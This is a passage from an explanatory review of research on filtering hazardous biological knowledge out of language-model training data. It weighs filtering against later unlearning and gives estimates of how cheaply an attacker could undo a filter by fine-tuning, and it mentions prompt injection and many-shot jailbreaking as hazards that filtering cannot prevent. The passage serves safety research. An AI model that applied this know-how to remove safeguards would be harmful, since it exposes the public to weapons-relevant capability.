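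Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of what had been lost. The computing cost rose with model size, from roughly $15 for 650 million parameters to between $47 and $79 for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They assume that recovering the lost knowledge takes roughly 10,000 fine-tuning steps, which use 305 million tokens, or about 0.06% of the model's original training data.

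Both groups agree that filtering lasts far longer than safeguards added later, though O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. They disagree more about what would hold an attacker back. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, since creating the WMDP tests and their collections of papers cost more than $200,000. That obstacle is small for viral proteins, because biologists share sequences in public databases. It may also be smaller than it looks for text filtered out of public web pages, since many of the originals are presumably still online. Filtering should work best where the dangerous details are scarce and only experts can supply them.

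A filter can also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one, apparently the filter from *Deep Ignorance*, that caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of what it removed was target material. The paper proposes training a model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in certain parameters, which the developer then deletes. In a model with 254 million parameters, this method was as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as filtering was. A developer could also keep a copy with those parameters intact for trusted users.

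Newer work also supports shaping behaviour early. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic text during pretraining improved a model's later behaviour and complemented post-training, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. The literature review in *DETER* (November 2026) still describes filtering as durable and later unlearning as quickly reversed.

### How far this carries to frontier models

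The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training this model once it scored 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and they describe it as weaker than other open models of its size. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable.

There is reason to expect filtering to help frontier models too, because its effect grew with model size in both the medical and the protein experiments, and in the protein experiments it also became harder to undo. But a frontier model may be able to work out a missing fact from related science that the filter left in, which none of these experiments tested. It can also search the web and read very long documents, so filtering's failure when passages were supplied probably matters more for a frontier agent than for a small model answering quiz questions.

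Developers have published little that would settle this. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful text out of their training data, but none explained what it had removed or how well the filter had worked. In its account of Opus 5, Anthropic mentions filtering by classification but does not name any subjects.

### Hazards that nobody has recognised yet

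These experiments are good evidence that removing knowledge of a known hazard early lasts longer than suppressing it later. They don't fully isolate the effect of timing, because the early and late safeguards also worked in different ways.

These studies also all began with a hazard that somebody had already identified. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made test, thousands of relevant papers and expert labels. Biological weapons were a familiar worry by then, as Anthropic's precautionary filters on Claude Opus 4 show. None of the studies tested whether filtering could have prevented an unforeseen hazard. To test that, researchers would have to choose what to remove using only what people knew at some earlier date, then check the model for hazards discovered since.

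For several of the surprises since 2022, it's hard to say what a developer could have removed from the training data. Prompt injection and many-shot jailbreaking exploit the ability to follow instructions and learn from examples, which models pick up from almost every kind of text. If Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, as Anthropic believes, leaving out books on computer security might not have prevented it. Persuasion draws on the same facts and fluency as a good explanation.

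Discovering a hazard late also makes this safeguard slow and expensive, because the developer has to retrain the model from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days on 128 specialised chips for one small model, whereas Anthropic retrained a classifier in under an hour.
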